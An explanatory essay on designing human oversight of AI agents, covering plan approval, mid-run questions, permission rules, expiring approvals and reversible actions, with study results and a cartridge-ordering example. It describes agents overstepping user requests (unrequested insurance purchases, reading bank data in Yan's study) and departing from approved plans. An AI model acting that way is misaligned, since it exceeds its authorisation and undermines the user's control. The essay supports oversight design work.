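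People do miss errors, however, and then an early check can prevent a loss as well as save time. Let e be the chance that the early check catches a wrong model number, f the chance that the final request does, and L the loss from a wrong order. If a miss at one check doesn't make a miss at the other more likely, the early check reduces the expected loss by

(1 − p₁) · e · (1 − f) · L

With a 10% chance of a wrong model, a 60% chance of catching it early, a 20% chance of catching it at the end and a loss of $348, the early check saves about $17 on average. In the one-minute version of the example, the check takes 2.8 seconds more than it saves, but almost anyone would spend that time to save $17.

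That result depends on the agent mentioning last year's order or the facilities note in its early question. If it mentions neither, the approver will probably accept "F-200" at step 1 as readily as at step 5.

An irreversible step also needs a check before it, however reliable the agent is. Under the model, a very reliable agent would finish all its steps before anyone checked them, which is fine for editing a photograph but too late for making a payment. Zhou and colleagues leave this to future work, suggesting mandatory checks for high-stakes actions and a model that accounts for money and risk as well as time.

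### What plan rejections show

Claude Code's usage figures seem to support plan approval. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user is about to get, and rejecting one wastes little effort because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

The gap doesn't prove that plan review catches more errors. Nobody has established how many of the rejected or accepted plans were wrong. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it made them think of something to add. Most permission requests are probably routine, while people who ask for a plan may do so because they expect to change it.

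Suppose ten of a hundred plans contain a serious error that isn't obvious from the text. Users could reject 39 of the hundred for reasons of taste and stop only about four of the ten, no more than they would by rejecting plans at random. Finding out whether plan review works requires giving people plans whose faults are already known.

### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, wrote plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

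The researchers counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. In all four groups, trust was well placed about half the time. Half of the original plans were sound, so someone who trusted all of them without reading would have done as well. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 97% trusted each sound one.

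That measure is somewhat harsh. The plan for paying the credit card bill had a flaw, but the agent still got the payment right in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The currency plan, however, put both required transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, in one step, although the software could carry out only one action per step. Unless the plan was edited, the agent always missed a transaction, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

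Editing the currency plan raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Across all six tasks, however, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, because people also changed plans that had nothing wrong with them. Involvement in planning therefore gave people a chance to fix mistakes but didn't make them better at telling which plans had mistakes. It also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

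Even a perfect plan can't include what the agent learns later. In He and colleagues' travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Fully automatic runs succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 23% when people could check each action but not edit the plan. Chen and colleagues point out that some of what an agent needs to know becomes visible only after a tool call succeeds, and that a permission prompt may appear after the agent has formed its plan.

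The office could approve "take the model from last year's order" before anyone, including the agent, had seen the facilities note. Agents also depart from their plans, as seen in coding logs, so an approved plan is weak evidence of what the agent did.

### Asking when the agent makes an assumption

An agent that asks a question during the run can use what it has just found. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly such a question loses its value. They took 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and gave agents that information at different points in the run, whether or not the agent had noticed it was missing. Some tasks had an unclear goal, and others didn't specify which data to use.

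Each score below is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. MCP-Atlas is a set of short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

| When the answer arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal missing | MCP-Atlas, data source missing | SWE-Bench Pro, goal missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the task | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
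| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal helped nearly as much after 10% of the run as at the start, but no longer helped at the 70% point. These runs take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action, which is hardly later than plan approval. An answer about the data source helped less, but still helped a little until about halfway through the run, perhaps because agents can find some of that information themselves.

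The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the software repairs, even a very late answer about the goal was much better than none. On TheAgentCompany's office tasks, when agents got the answer about the goal made no clear difference, but they failed most of those tasks even with complete instructions. Each column in the table is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows mean little.

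Agents left to themselves ask late. In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but an agent can only ask about an assumption it has noticed, and the cartridge agent hadn't noticed that it was assuming the model.

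A program can pause the agent and ask the user in the agent's place when it finds two model numbers in the run, or when a value for an irreversible purchase comes only from an old document. A wrong value is easy to correct at that point, and a question such as "F-200 or F-210?" is easier to answer than a plan is to review.

### Stopping when the options narrow

Some choices have no right answer that a program can check. Zhou and colleagues' first participants tried a hotel task in which the agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. They found it hard to say whether that was an error, because it depended on what they cared about. If the agent had stopped while both hotels were still on the list, they would only have had to say which they preferred.

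A stop at this point would also let the user restore an option that a filter had removed, if the agent names the rule and the best option it rejected. None of the experiments described here tests such a stop on its own. Stopping after every filter would soon tire the user, so software might require a stop only when the filter relies on an unverified value or removes an option that meets all the user's stated limits. Both conditions would apply to the F-210s.

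### Rules written before the run

In the experiment with 113 people mentioned earlier, rules written in advance blocked the fewest unwanted actions, even though rules don't depend on the agent noticing anything or on anyone being present. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

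One group answered an approval request for every action. A second answered only the requests that an automated reviewer passed on, including those for all seven unwanted actions. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | People | Unwanted actions blocked | Requests per person |
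|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automated reviewer first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After adjustment for the mix and order of actions, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action did. The 14.5-point difference from the automated reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

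Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules seldom determined whether an action went ahead. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Participants with rules approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who were asked to approve every action. Part of this difference may be selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the request. But even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of unwanted actions went ahead. We can't tell why from Yan's experiment. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that the matter was already under control.

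The study simulated a single day, with nothing real at stake. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar among the people recruited at the start. The categories were broad, so a "never" on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted, which is a good reason to choose "ask". That reason doesn't apply to private information, where "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

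Real users often make the opposite mistake. Anthropic describes Claude Code rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which in practice is much the same as allowing any command. Claude Code's auto mode sets such rules aside because those commands would otherwise skip the reviewer.

The rule "Ask before spending money" would only have sent the F-200 order to someone with no reason to refuse it. A rule that requires evidence, such as proof that a cartridge fits, is more useful, but someone has to foresee the problem to write it.

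### When an approval should lapse

The earlier someone approves an action, the more can change before the agent takes it. In an opinion column, *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a machinery purchase. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. Tsipursky argues that an approval should cover only the transaction shown on the screen, and should lapse if the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially.

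A change is material if it could alter the approver's decision, which is also the test for choosing what to show an approver. Suppose the office has approved the purchase of twelve F-210s for $372 from a shop that takes returns.

| What changes before the purchase | Does the approval still hold? |
|---|---|
| The price falls to $365 | Yes |
| The price rises to $390 | Only if the approver agreed to a limit of $400, not to the price |
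| The agent switches to F-200 | No, because it is a different product |
| The shop stops taking returns | No, because a mistake now costs far more |
| The agent finds a message saying the dispensers are going back to the supplier | No, although the order itself hasn't changed |

Software can handle the first four rows if the approval records the item, quantity, highest price, latest delivery date, seller and return terms. Just before paying, the software checks the order against these details and requests approval again only if the order doesn't meet them. The last row is harder because the order still matches the approval. The approval would also have to record the facts it relied on, such as "the office has two dispensers that take F-210", and something would have to recognise that the message contradicts one of them.

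An approved plan gives software little to check the final request against. "Buy the cheapest lot that arrives by Friday" doesn't specify a product, so approving it can't authorise a particular purchase the way approving a request with a model number can. The plan can set limits for the final request, but the approver still has to see what the agent proposes to buy.

Tsipursky also wants approvals to expire, and gives the example of a five-minute permission for one narrowly defined action. A time limit guards against changes that nobody thought to record, and it stops an old approval from covering a later payment. Very short limits would bring back the stream of requests that makes people stop reading them. Chen and colleagues note that even a few seconds can matter when an agent works by clicking on a screen, because the page may change between the agent's check and its click.

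### Making the last step less final

Sometimes the agent can choose an action that is easier to undo. It can save a message as a draft, move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, reserve an item before paying for it, or buy from a shop that takes returns. An approver who is unsure about a request may find such an option more useful than another paragraph of context.

If 5% of such cartridge orders are wrong, and a wrong one costs $348 on final sale but $15 where the shop takes returns, the option to return them is worth 5% of the $333 difference, or about $17. The office should therefore accept a price up to $17 higher from the shop that takes returns. An agent told only to find the cheapest lot would choose the final sale however little it saved.

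A delay before the action takes effect can serve the same purpose. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by the option to undo. People then don't have to approve every small step, but the action goes ahead if nobody is looking. For an irreversible action, it is safer for the reservation or draft to expire by default unless someone confirms it.

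All of these help only if someone notices the error in time. People find out that cartridges don't fit as soon as they try to install them, well within most return periods. But they may not miss a deleted file until the software has emptied the recycle bin, and a ten-minute delay on an email doesn't help if nobody rereads it. A reservation is most useful when someone has a specific check to make before it runs out. If the shop will hold the F-200s until Wednesday noon, a colleague has time to look at the dispensers.
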